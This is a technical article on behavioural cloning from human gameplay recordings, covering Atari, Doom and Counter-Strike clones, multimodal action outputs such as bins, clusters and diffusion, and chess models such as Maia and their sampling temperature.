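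| Q*bert | 163 | 23,464 | 9,692 | 41% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 4,740 | 1,812 | 38% |
| Space Invaders | 159 | 1,776 | 565 | 25% |
| Doom, collecting health | 3.1 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 35% |
| Doom, deathmatch | 2.5 | 93.1 | 13.1 | 12% |
| Downwell | 92 | 1,055 | 81 | −1% |
| Crypt of the NecroDancer | 0 | 440 | about 4 | 1% |
| Super Hexagon | 3.3 | 112.5 | 4.6 | 1% |
| Boson X | 0 | 171 | 2.4 | 1% |
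| The Binding of Isaac: Rebirth | 288 | 2,046 | 463 | 10% |
| BeamNG.drive | 28 | 3,525 | 477 | 13% |

The human score for the Atari games is the average of the best 5% of recorded games, so the clone's 41% in Q*bert is relative to very good play. But the Atari and Doom figures are the best results from several choices of data and timing, which makes the clones look better than they are.

Even the weak clones had learned parts of the games. In The Binding of Isaac, the clone went through doors and shot towards enemies. In Crypt of the NecroDancer, it moved through tunnels and hit nearby monsters, but often threw away its weapon or killed itself with a bomb. In Boson X, a platform-jumping game, it jumped at the right moments but often not far enough. In Super Hexagon, it moved in the right direction but stopped too early or too late. That game ends at the first collision, and the clone survived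 4.6 seconds on average, compared with nearly two minutes for the human players. A clone can therefore score close to random even when many of its actions are sensible.

### Correcting for reflexes

Synchronising the files does not remove the player's reaction time. The 1992 flight project had corrected for this with a fixed delay, and Kanervisto and colleagues measured how much the correction matters by training networks with different shifts. For a shift of d frames, they paired frame i with the action recorded at frame i + d, so a positive d moves each action back towards the frame that probably prompted it.

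In the larger Atari collection, a shift of five frames, or 83 milliseconds, clearly raised the scores in Q*bert, Montezuma's Revenge and Space Invaders. It made little difference in Ms. Pac-Man, and Video Pinball did best without a shift, though even then its clone scored worse than random play. In the two Doom scenarios, a shift of two frames, or 114 milliseconds, helped slightly.

Players in a second Atari collection used a version of the game that waited for them to act, which should shorten the delay between a picture and their response to it. The best shift there was only two frames, or 33 milliseconds, for Montezuma's Revenge and Space Invaders. This supports the explanation that the shift corrects for human delay.

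The researchers recommend pairing each action with the frame 100 milliseconds earlier. That is shorter than the typical visual reaction time, which *Lumine* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts at 200 to 250 milliseconds, probably because players, like the pilots, anticipate some events, so a single shift has to compromise between planned actions and reactions. The shift also makes the clone act about a tenth of a second sooner than the player did, unless it delays its actions as the flight autopilots did.

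### Better recordings or more of them

In the benchmark, Kanervisto and colleagues also tested whether a network learns more from a few good playthroughs than from many of mixed quality. They trained networks on all the playthroughs in the large Atari collection, on the better half, and on the best 5%. In Q*bert, using only the best 5% raised the clone's score from barely above random to more than 20% of the human score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the choice of data made no significant difference.

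They then cut the training data to the two best games. In Space Invaders, a clone trained on about 20,000 frames scored 193, and one trained on all 4 million frames scored 190. Kanervisto and colleagues cite results like this to suggest that a very small amount of good data can be enough. But random play scores 159, so both clones had learned almost nothing, and comparing them is weak evidence about data quality. The Q*bert result is stronger evidence for selecting good games, although the score dropped sharply when training used less than the best 5%.

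A high score does not guarantee useful recordings, either. In the Doom scenario in which players collect health packs, all three people got the highest possible score in every recorded game. Clones trained on one person's games averaged between 4 and 11 points, depending on the person. The researchers suggest that the players' styles differed. Some ways of playing perfectly may be easier to predict from a single frame, for example because they rely less on memory, but the study did not test this. Training on all three players' recordings did no better here than training on the best single player's, but it did help in the deathmatch scenario, which has more kinds of enemies and weapons.

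### How much depends on the training run

All these comparisons assume that training the same network twice gives about the same player. Kanervisto and colleagues trained each network three times and averaged the scores. In their runs, the prediction error kept falling long after the game scores stopped improving.

A related project shows how unreliable a single run can be. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes an entry in a 2019 competition to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, where a player earns more for each step towards it. The team chose cloning partly because they expected it to be more stable than reinforcement learning, and they finished fifth of 40. Afterwards they trained the same program six more times and tested it over 200 games at each of many points during training. Stopping at the right moment raised the average reward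 by 38%, from 9.5 to 13.1. Some gap between the highest and lowest of many noisy tests would appear by chance, and most neighbouring tests did not differ significantly, but the team reports that this jump was statistically significant.

The runs also differed in what they had learned. The clones reliably gathered wood and made a crafting table, but seldom placed it, even when they needed it for the next tool. When the researchers added a fixed rule that took over crafting, the rewards of three clones trained with identical code rose by 30%, 37% and 92%. The clone that gained 92% had apparently learned skills that its trouble with crafting had hidden.

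*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen while the prediction error falls smoothly. Training adjusts the network after each small random batch of examples, so its parameters always jitter a little. The effect on a single prediction is negligible, but in closed-loop play a tiny difference can grow over hundreds of steps until a simulated walker falls over. The researchers found large swings in reward between consecutive updates, even with plentiful data and a perfectly consistent demonstrator. Larger networks did not help, but averaging the parameters over recent updates did, with almost no extra computation.

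This averaging may not help in every setting. Cowling tried it on the robot arm and found no measurable effect, with 33 successes in 50 trials compared with 34 without it. Those trials also show how noisy short tests are. When the same trained policy was tested twice on ten placements of the ball, the two results differed by two successes on average. Large projects can seldom afford to repeat training runs. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* trained each model once because of the cost, and argues that such training usually varies little between runs and that trends across different amounts of data offer some reassurance. The smaller Minecraft clones give a reason to treat modest differences between single runs with caution.

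### Which limits have gone

Much of the weakness of the 2020 clones came from the equipment of the time. Kanervisto and colleagues had to use a network fast enough to keep up with a running game. They trained it on an hour of play and gave it one blurry frame at a time. Yue and colleagues' 2026 model makes 20 decisions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card and receives a history of frames at 192 by 192 pixels. It chooses keys and mouse movements one after another, basing each choice on the previous ones, which avoids the impossible combinations that separate predictions produce. A single model plays many 3D games and is competitive with people in several that don't need complex planning, whereas the benchmark trained a separate network for each game.

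Tan and colleagues removed the limit on image detail in the role-playing game Genshin Impact. Their network has 7 billion parameters. It receives a record of its earlier actions and frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels, which are sharp enough for menu text to be legible. A new frame arrives every 200 milliseconds, roughly a human reaction time, and the network plans six short sets of key presses for that interval so that it can still tap a key quickly.

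Developers still have to decide how to handle idle frames. Tan and colleagues deleted 95% of the idle actions from their recordings, and Yue and colleagues told their players not to record waiting periods. *Player-1* (2026), which trains on recordings from 172 games, keeps "wait" as a separate action, so its policy can learn to stand still where the players did. *GameWAM* (2026) deletes redundant idle frames from Minecraft recordings and pairs each action with the state immediately before it, which does not correct for the player's reaction time.

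## Counter-Strike: when players answer the same situation differently

Most of the small projects trained on a few hours of play by one to three people. Much more play can be recorded from Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a team shooter released in 2012, because strangers play it on public servers where anyone can watch. For *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) collected 5.5 million frames, or 95 hours, by joining such matches as a spectator. Actions in the same situation vary far more among many strangers than in the play of one careful demonstrator, and in this game much of the variation is in mouse movements, which can be almost any size.

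### Recording strangers

The clone played deathmatch, in which two teams shoot at each other and dead players reappear in random places, so long-term strategy matters little. A script followed whichever player was doing best at the time and saved 16 images a second. Pearce and Zhu later removed the stretches where players stood still.

Spectators cannot see which keys a player presses, so the researchers wrote an inverse dynamics model, a set of rules that inferred the actions from the player's position, speed, ammunition and other data. A drop in ammunition means the player fired. Movement keys are harder to infer, because a player may slow down after releasing a key, switching to a heavier gun, bumping into something or getting shot. The scraped recordings therefore contain wrong labels as well as a mixture of styles.

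The second set of recordings was much smaller and cleaner. It contained about 3.3 hours of play on the main map by one player ranked in the top 10%, with every key press logged exactly. The researchers muted the sound and covered the radar so that the player had no information the network would lack, and they allowed only actions the network could take. They trained the network first on the larger set from many players and then on the expert's recordings. They extrapolated that a network trained only on expert play would have needed about 20 hours of it to match what this one achieved with two.

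### Why aiming invites averaging

At first the network predicted mouse movements as numbers and was trained to minimize squared error. When two paths were open, it turned toward a point midway between them, like the policy that steered into the pillar. The controls allow this because the mouse can move to any angle between two targets, whereas a key is either down or up. If one enemy is 20 degrees to the left and another is 20 degrees to the right, averaging the correct aim for each produces a shot between them.

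Pearce and Zhu had the network choose mouse movements from a set of bins instead of predicting them as numbers. There were 19 horizontal options, from −300 to 300, and 13 vertical ones, from −50 to 50. The network trained on cross-entropy, so it could learn that two opposite turns were both likely without favouring the turn between them. The bins were closer together near the centre, where the horizontal options were 0, 2, 4 and 10, than at the edge, where they were 200 and 300. Small corrections decide whether a shot hits, and precision matters less in a large turn.

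Binning rounds mouse movements, so a movement of 250 has to become 200 or 300. A finer grid reduces this rounding but leaves fewer examples in each bin. Cross-entropy also ignores the distance between bins. If a player moved the mouse by 300, the loss is the same whether the policy puts the remaining probability on 200 or on −300.

Pearce and Zhu also predicted the horizontal and vertical movements separately. As with predicting keys separately, the risk is that the network may combine the horizontal turn towards one enemy with the vertical movement towards another. Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, found that choosing the two angles independently caused unwanted behaviour when several attractive targets were in view. Their bots instead chose both angles together from a 15 by 11 grid of 165 combinations. With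 the same change, the Counter-Strike network would have had 247 combinations to learn.

Bins preserve the differences between players' choices during training, but the program still has to pick one action. Choosing movement keys and mouse movements at random made the clone jerky, so Pearce and Zhu always used the most probable ones. If 55% of players turn left at a corner and 45% turn right, the clone then always turns left, even though the network has learned both turns. Pearce and Zhu did choose at random whether to reload, jump or fire, because the probability of these actions seldom rose above one half and the clone would otherwise hardly ever have taken them.

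### How well the clone played

The table gives kills per minute and kills per death against the game's medium-difficulty bots and against people online.

| Player | Kills per minute, bots | Kills per death, bots | Kills per minute, people | Kills per death, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, crowd data only | 2.23 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Clone, crowd then expert data | 3.72 | 2.09 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
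| Built-in medium bot | 2.41 | 1.00 | | |
| Person with little gaming experience | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Casual player | 3.51 | 2.48 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Strong player | 7.80 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 2.34 |

The final clone beat the medium bots and played about as well as the casual player, though each human result is based on ten minutes of play. In a separate aiming exercise with a fixed position and unarmed enemies, the clone made 26.9 kills a minute, compared with 26.2 for the casual player and 33.2 for the strong one.

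The expert data raised the clone's kill rate against bots by two thirds. Pearce and Zhu take this as evidence that converging on a single skilled style is important. The expert recordings also had exact labels and came from a player who saw only what the network saw, so the gain cannot be credited to style alone.

Snipers made up about 20% of the crowd data, and they move less and aim differently from players with rifles. Training on everyone gave 1.61 kills per minute, compared with 1.68 for training only on players with the AK-47 rifle and 2.16 for training on players with the AK-47 or the similar M4A1. The difference between the first two results is within the margin of error, but the third is clearly better, although it used only 40% of the data. This also supports the view that mixing styles can hurt performance more than the extra recordings improve it.

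### Outputs that can hold several actions

An arcade claw machine makes the alternatives to binning easier to compare. The player sets two numbers together, how far the claw moves sideways and how far back, and then the claw drops. In this example, one toy is at the back left and another is at the front right, and players choose each equally often. A policy trained with squared error predicts the average of the two positions, so it drops the claw in the empty middle. A policy with separate bins for each direction learns the right values but samples them independently, so half its attempts end at the empty back right or front left.

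A mixture output lets the network describe several options at once. For each it predicts a centre, a spread and a weight, and the probability of an action a is the weighted sum of the bell curves around those centres:

p(a | o) = Σₖ wₖ(o) N(a; μₖ(o), σₖ(o)²)

A mixture of two bell curves can centre one on each toy. A single bell curve fits best when it is wide and centred between the toys, so the most probable action is again to miss both. Mixtures solve the claw problem in theory, but the network has to find the centres, spreads and weights together.

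*Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022) first sorts all recorded actions into k clusters by similarity and stores the centre of each, so the network does not have to predict the centres. Each recorded action is then its nearest centre plus a small offset. From the recent observations, the network predicts a probability and an offset for each cluster. Training penalises only the offset for the cluster the demonstrator used, so an action aimed at one toy does not train the offset for the other. In play, the program draws a cluster according to the probabilities and adds the predicted offset to its centre.

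This restores the precision that bins lose, and the number of options no longer grows with the number of controls. With bins, ten for each of nine robot joints would make a billion combinations. But each cluster has only one offset in a given situation, so if two toys lie so close together that they share a cluster, the offset will point between them.

Shafiullah and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and a simulated car. In one task, a scripted demonstrator pushed two blocks into two squares, choosing the first block and its square at random. The clustered policy completed the task in 71% of runs, while six other methods never did. Most of the six could reach a block, but some then got into situations that weren't in the recordings, and others kept switching between plans. When the researchers replaced the clusters with a mixture output, performance fell to 30% of the original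 level in the driving task and to 83% and 86% in two robot tasks. With evenly spaced bins instead of clusters, it stayed at or above 90% of the original level in all three. Offering distinct options at all probably helped more than clustering them.

The driving task also shows why a success rate is a poor measure of how much of the recorded behaviour a clone has recovered. Half the demonstrations passed a building on the left and half on the right. The clustered policy went left in 34% of runs and right in 64%. A simpler method that averages over similar recorded situations went right every time and had a success rate of 100%, compared with 98% for the clustered policy.

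Diffusion models work without bins or clusters. During training, a program adds random noise to each recorded action, from a little to so much that almost nothing of the action remains. The network receives the observation, the noisy action and the amount of noise, and learns to predict the noise. To act, the program starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps. Although training usually penalizes squared error, the result need not be an average of the recorded actions. While there is a lot of noise, the best correction points to the middle of the claw machine. Once the partly cleaned action is nearer one toy, it most likely came from a recording aimed at that toy, so the next steps move it there. Flow models are similar but learn a direction of travel from noise to action. Both kinds of model produce the two claw movements together, so they keep valid pairs intact. They can be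 slow because the network may have to run several times per action, and a game with 16 actions a second allows about 60 milliseconds for all of it.

*Diffusion Policy* (2023) tested this approach on 15 simulated and real robot tasks and found it consistently better than earlier methods. This is limited evidence of how well the approach handles disagreement between demonstrators, because they rarely disagree in the common simulated benchmarks. Datres and colleagues cite other work that attributes the gains on such tasks mainly to repeatedly refining an answer and to the noise used in training.

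### Actions between the options

Generative policies, which turn random numbers into actions, can still omit one of the players' options or produce an action between two of them. In the simplest case, a policy draws one number u from a standard bell curve and should steer left (−1) when u is negative and right (+1) when u is positive. A neural network is a continuous function, so as u passes through zero, the steering must take every value in between, including straight ahead. If the steering can change by at most L for each unit of u, this transition covers a range of u at least 2/L wide. About 38% of draws fall in that range when L = 2, and about 4% when L = 20. A policy can narrow this range by making the function steeper, or avoid it by dropping one of the options.

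Datres and colleagues proved a general version of this limit, in which the steepness of the function, relative to the distance between options, caps how many options can each receive a given share of the probability. In their navigation tasks with two and four routes, the learned functions were steep and the policies succeeded in 100% and 99% of runs. In the two tasks with 16 routes, the functions were much flatter. About half of the random inputs sampled between one route and another produced invalid paths, and success fell to 47% and 41%, even though the policies had learned nearly all the routes. Common techniques for stabilising training restrict steepness, so they may make this problem worse.

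Some policies fail differently because they represent the choice as a hidden code. During training, one part of the network converts the recorded action into a code, and another part reconstructs the action from the code and the observation. In play there is no recorded action, so the program draws the code at random. To make random codes usable, training penalises codes that differ too much from them. Telling 16 equally common routes apart takes four bits, and the stronger the penalty, the fewer bits the code carries. If the penalty is too strong, the code carries no information about the route. Datres and colleagues conclude that the default penalty in ACT, a widely used robot method, is likely to leave only one option.

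A policy can sometimes lose an option and still do its job. One study recorded a surgical robot grasping tissue in two different ways. Plain regression averaged the two and never succeeded, while another policy dropped one of the ways but succeeded in 85% of trials. That may be enough for a robot that only has to pick up the tissue, but a game character meant to resemble a population of players would be missing half of the recorded behavior.

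### Committing to one option

A policy that has learned both routes can still switch back and forth between them. Suppose it chooses left or right ten times, which takes about 0.6 seconds at 16 decisions a second. If each choice is equally likely to be left or right and doesn't depend on the earlier ones, the chance that all ten agree is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. The policy typically ends up only about three steps to one side instead of ten. This is close to where the averaging policy ends up, though by a less steady path, and it may not be enough to clear the pillar.

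The changing view corrects some of this. Suppose 90% of players continued left after one step to the left, 99% after the second step, and 99.9% after each later one. The chance that all ten choices agree is then about 88%. If the view changes so little that the share continuing left stays at 60%, the chance is about 1%.

In a shooter, moving the mouse shifts the whole image, so once a policy starts turning toward one target, the new view should quickly reinforce that choice. Choosing between waiting behind a wall and leaving to attack changes nothing on the screen until the player moves. A policy that hesitates may also drift into views that the recordings don't cover. The Counter-Strike clone always took the most probable action for its movement keys and mouse. This gives the same answer to the same view, but when two options are nearly equal, a small change in the image can reverse the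 choice.

Memory also helps a policy stay consistent, since earlier frames may show which way it has been going. Without a history of observations, the clustered policy of Shafiullah and colleagues fell to 65% of its usual performance in the driving task and lost less in the other tasks.

Many recent methods predict several actions at once, which robotics researchers call action chunking. The policy makes one random choice and then carries out, say, the next ten actions, so all ten belong to the same plan. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that a demonstrator's subgoals and habits, such as which hand to use, persist over many steps but are missing from the recorded observations. However, carrying out more actions before taking a new observation has given mixed results.

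The drawback is slower reactions. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) notes that the later actions in a chunk rest on increasingly outdated information. In Counter-Strike, a clone using chunks of ten actions would be unable to respond for about half a second after an enemy stepped into view. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) tries to reduce the trade-off by predicting a new chunk at every step, keeping the earlier ones, and training a second network to choose among their actions for the current moment.

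It is also uncertain how much of the benefit of chunking comes from commitment. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compared chunks with policies that predict a single action from an older observation. On human demonstrations from the LIBERO robot benchmark, the delayed policies fitted people's behaviour just as well and succeeded at least as often. This agrees with the earlier evidence that correcting for reaction time helps a clone. But Datres and colleagues found almost no disagreement in LIBERO, so a policy had little to commit to. The result therefore does not show what chunks would do for a player facing two equally good routes.

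### Cloning one style at a time

One can also reduce the disagreement before training by giving each style its own policy, as the flight researchers did with their pilots. In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, Spick, Bradley and colleagues (2024) recorded about 541,000 frames from 10 people playing 41 deathmatches of Doom II. They trained separate clones on the three players who won most often. Besides the screen image, the clones received the distance to each surface and a map labelling the objects in view, both taken directly from the game. These two extra inputs roughly doubled the clones' ratio of kills to deaths.

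The researchers called one clone aggressive, one safe and one balanced, based on how they moved and fought. The table compares each player's average kills and deaths with those of their clone. The people played against each other and the clones played against simple built-in bots, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Style | Player's kills | Player's deaths | Clone's kills | Clone's deaths |
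|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 20.1 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| Balanced | 15.8 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Safe | 15.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.6 |

The safe player's clone also learned to avoid the centre of the map, where most of the fighting took place, and it died least often. The other two clones are harder to tell apart. They made almost the same number of kills, and the clone of the player who died more often died less often than the other. Spick and colleagues compared the routes by eye, and the bright patches on their maps partly mark walls where a clone got stuck. The evidence that a clone can inherit a player's style is therefore good for the safe player and weaker for the other two.

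Separating styles also lowers performance. A clone trained on all three of these players made 11 kills, more than any clone trained on just one of them, while a clone trained on the three weakest players made 5.1. The first clone had more data than the single-player clones and learned only from good players, so pooling the best players can help even though pooling everyone may not.

Spick and colleagues found that sorting mouse movements into bins did not work in Doom, so they went back to predicting numbers, with three times the penalty when the predicted turn had the wrong direction. The model still averages players' different turns. If half the players turn left by 1 and half turn right by 1, the best prediction under this rule is just to one side of zero. If 90% turn right, the best prediction is a right turn of 0.5, compared with 0.8 under ordinary squared error. The rule makes a clone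 turn less when the direction is uncertain, which may be part of why the researchers found its movement smoother and more human.

They also compared the turning speeds of the clones and of an agent trained by reinforcement learning with those of human players. The distance from the human distribution, where zero means identical, was 0.02 for the clones and 0.14 for the other agent. Some of the gap arose because that agent could choose only from a fixed list of turning speeds and often used the fastest.

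### Whether a clone looks human

The clone had some of the habits of human Counter-Strike players. Pearce and Zhu saw it pause in the middle of a turn, as a person does when the mouse reaches the edge of the pad, and the version trained only on recordings of many different players sometimes shot at chickens. The clone also made mistakes that people do not, such as ignoring an enemy who had just stepped behind cover.

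In their numerical comparison, how humanlike an agent's movement is depends on which humans it is compared with. They recorded where each player spent time on the map and calculated the least work needed to turn one pattern into another. The crowd and the expert were 0.97 apart. A clone trained on the crowd was 0.45 from the crowd. After further training on the expert, it was 0.35 from the expert but 0.94 from the crowd. The built-in bot was 0.62 from the crowd, so by this measure it moved more like the crowd than the human expert did.

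Justesen and colleagues built a shooter, similar to the commercial game Valorant, in which two attackers try to plant a bomb and two defenders try to stop them. They recorded 28 players for 48.6 hours and trained bots on the recordings. The bots received distances to objects in 225 directions, sounds, and facts about the match instead of pixels. Twenty experienced gamers then watched and judged 32 clips of 15 seconds each, half from matches between people and half from matches between bots.

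| Answer | Clips of people | Clips of bots |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 30% |
| Unsure | 15% | 16% |
| Bot | 25% | 54% |

The bots' 30% is half the 60% for real players, which a perfect imitation would match, though Justesen and colleagues regard it as a sign that the bots can pass for people. The judges were far from reliable, since they mistook a quarter of the human clips for bots. The clips were also short, at fifteen seconds, and the researchers selected ones without inactive periods, which removed one way of telling bots from people.

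The bots moved faster than human players, which the judges may have noticed. The researchers used the game's records to compare how often various values occurred in human and bot matches, again with zero for identical distributions. For kills per round, the bots used in the test scored 0.002 when attacking and 0.001 when defending. For average speed, they scored 0.55 and 0.62, close to the 0.65 scored by another network whose attacking speeds did not overlap with the players' at all. People in such a game slow down to listen, hide or wait for a partner, and the bots may have done so too rarely, though the study did not test this explanation.

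## Chess: imitating players at a chosen rating

The Counter-Strike clone always made its most probable mouse movement, because random choices made it jerky. In chess, always choosing the most probable move can make a clone stronger than the people it learned from, which is a drawback if it is supposed to play like them. Chess suits the study of this effect because both players see the whole board and moves come from a finite list, so a network cannot average two of them as the Counter-Strike clone did with mouse movements. Regular online players also have a rating, which rises when they win and falls when they lose, so researchers can sort games by skill before training.

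### Nine networks for nine levels

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves. The training games came from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was then 1525. Each network trained on 12 million games in which both players' ratings fell in the same 100-point range. The lowest range started at 1100 and the highest at 1900.

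The researchers built Maia by adapting the network of Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Maia learned from people's moves instead. Leela also searches through possible continuations, but Maia plays without any search because even a short one lowered the accuracy of its predictions by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving the network the last six moves by each player raised accuracy by about 3 points.

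Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a model's first choice is the move the human played. To measure it, McIlroy-Young and colleagues drew 10,000 games for each rating range from a month whose games they had kept out of training. They dropped each player's first five moves, which many people play from memory, and any position in which the player had less than 30 seconds left. About 500,000 positions per range remained.

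They also tested two existing ways of making a weaker opponent. Chess sites often limit how many moves ahead Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can look. Fifteen versions limited in this way matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and all of them matched strong players more often than weak ones. The versions that looked furthest ahead were the best predictors at almost every human level, although they played far better than the people they were predicting. The second method used versions of Leela from earlier stages of its training. The best of these matched 46% of moves, but each version was about equally accurate for weak and strong players. These results suggest that a program weakened until it loses as often as an 1100-rated player does not necessarily make the same mistakes as that player.

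The Maia networks predicted the player's move 46% to 53% of the time, and each did best on players near its own level. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8% on players rated about 1200, and the 1900 network at 52.9% on players rated about 1900. Networks for different levels often agreed, and any two that the researchers compared chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions.

When a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent could take it for nothing, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab, the University of Toronto group that built Maia, had thought it possible that weaker players make good moves with random blunders mixed in, in which case nobody could have predicted the blunders.

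### From Maia to Maia-3

Maia-2, released in 2024, replaced the nine networks with a single one that receives both players' ratings. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, presented Maia-3, which processes the 64 squares separately and learns how they relate to one another in a given position. It represents a rating k as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

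e(k) = (1 − k/5000) e(weak) + (k/5000) e(strong)

A 1500-rated player is represented as 70% weak and 30% strong, and a user can set any level between weak and strong. The table compares models on the same 884,049 positions from games played on Lichess in 2022. Allie is a model from another group that reads a game as a sequence of moves, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model.

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
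|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

For weak and average players, accuracy levels off at around 50%, and larger networks hardly raise it. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players' decisions are simple to model but inconsistent, so even a perfect model would often guess wrong. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves depend on subtler features of the position. For these players, Maia-3 beat the best earlier model without search by up to 5 percentage points. Including earlier positions helped most with weaker players. In the smallest version of Maia-3, adding the previous seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, probably because recent moves give some information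 about the player.

Maia-3 is less reliable for the very strongest players. Carlson (2026) points out in *Matilda* that its training gave all games above 2600 together no more weight than a single 100-point range below that. Carlson added a small network that receives Stockfish's evaluations of Maia-3's 16 most probable moves and adjusts their probabilities. For players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.2%. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's most probable move was a tactical mistake and the player had instead found the move Stockfish rated best. Search had made the original Maia's predictions worse, but the best players calculate far enough ahead that a network without search misses part of what they do. The same method in the board game Go improved predictions for professionals but not for amateurs.

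Carlson also had to check who the players were, because a clone trained on the unfiltered data above a rating of 3000 would have learned mostly from machines. Declared chess programs and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made up 76% to 98% of that data.

### Why Maia plays above its training level

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia plays better than the players it learned from. They liken playing Maia 1100 to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players". Its members make different mistakes, and their most popular move is often a good one.

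Suppose 60% of players find the right move in one position and the other 40% split evenly among four bad ones. A network trained on their games learns these probabilities. If the program then always plays the most common move, it is right every time, although only 60% of the players are. In another position, 55% of players fall for the same trap and 45% find the right move. The program makes the 55%'s mistake every time, so it does worse there than the people it learned from.

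Temperature lets a user choose between drawing moves at random and always taking the most common one. The usual formula raises each learned probability pᵢ to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table shows how often the program plays the right move in the two positions.

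| Temperature | Mistakes scatter | Most players fall for one trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 31% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Whether a low temperature helps overall depends on how common each kind of position is. If a share s of positions are of the first kind and the rest are traps, a player finds the right move in 0.6s + 0.45(1 − s) of all positions, and the low-temperature program finds it in s. The program does better when s exceeds about 53%. Maia's strength suggests that scattered mistakes outweigh shared ones in ordinary play. The clean-up effect in the flight simulator had the same cause, but those mistakes came from one pilot.

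### When a clone can beat every player in its data

Doing better than the average player is easier than beating the best one in the recordings. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a clone can do the latter. In their model, k players can all face the same positions, and each recorded move comes from one of them chosen at random. With unlimited data, training on cross-entropy produces a policy f that averages the players' probabilities:

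f(move | position) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(move | position)

Every move has a reward, such as the chance of winning after it. The expected reward R adds up these rewards, weighted by the probability of each move, so the reward of the averaged policy is the average of the players' rewards:

R(f) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

So at a temperature of 1, the clone can't beat the best player. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have made the move in any position. If the better players faced the harder positions more often, the clone might beat the best player.

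Zhang and colleagues then proved that sampling at any sufficiently low temperature beats the best player if and only if always taking the most probable move does. That condition holds, for example, for a single player who knows the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. It also holds for five players who are each perfect in a different fifth of all positions and choose at random among 30 legal moves in the rest. Each of them finds the best move in about 23% of positions. In the averaged policy, the best move has a probability of about 23% in every position and each other move has less than 3%, so a program that takes the most probable move always plays the best one. The condition fails when there are enough traps that most players fall for, and neither example includes any.

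To test the theory, the researchers trained three networks with 50 million parameters each on Lichess games from 2023. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The networks received only the text of the moves so far, with no picture of the board, player ratings or rules. Each network then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and the researchers calculated its rating from the results.

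At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players' choices varied most in the games up to 1000 and least in those up to 1500. If stronger players agree more, including on their mistakes, a vote corrects less. But such common positions come mostly from the opening and the endgame, and the experiment compared only three networks. The two successful networks also ended up at about the same rating. The experiment doesn't rule out that 1500 is roughly the limit for a network of this size that plays without seeing the board, which would produce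 the same results.

To find where the improvement comes from, the researchers took 100 games by the weakest network and compared each move it made at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 alternatives drawn at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the gain came from a few positions, some with gains of more than 5 points. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. The researchers stress that a low temperature removes errors, and that their results are not evidence of ideas beyond those of the players.

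Someone who wants a realistic 1100-rated opponent should therefore sample moves at a temperature of 1, so that blunders occur about as often as in human games. But each move is then drawn from the choices of a whole population of players, so the program may open like a cautious player and attack like a reckless one ten moves later, unless the earlier moves it receives as input are enough to keep it consistent.

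### Models of individual players

A model of one person avoids this mixture. In 2022, members of the Maia team continued training a Maia network on the games of one player at a time. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), this extra training improved the network's predictions only with about 5,000 games per player, and made them worse with 1,000. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours.

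Tang and colleagues reduced the requirement to about 20 games with Maia4All. Maia-2 adjusts its predictions using a list of numbers stored for each of 11 rating ranges. The researchers first selected players at every level who had long records, whom they call prototypes, gave each one a separate list, and trained the whole network on their games. This made the network sensitive to differences between people as well as between ratings.

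A second network compares a new player's available games with those of the prototypes to find the most similar prototypes. The new player's list starts as a weighted average of those prototypes' lists. Training then adjusts only this list, since 20 games contain far too little information to retrain the millions of parameters in the rest of the network.

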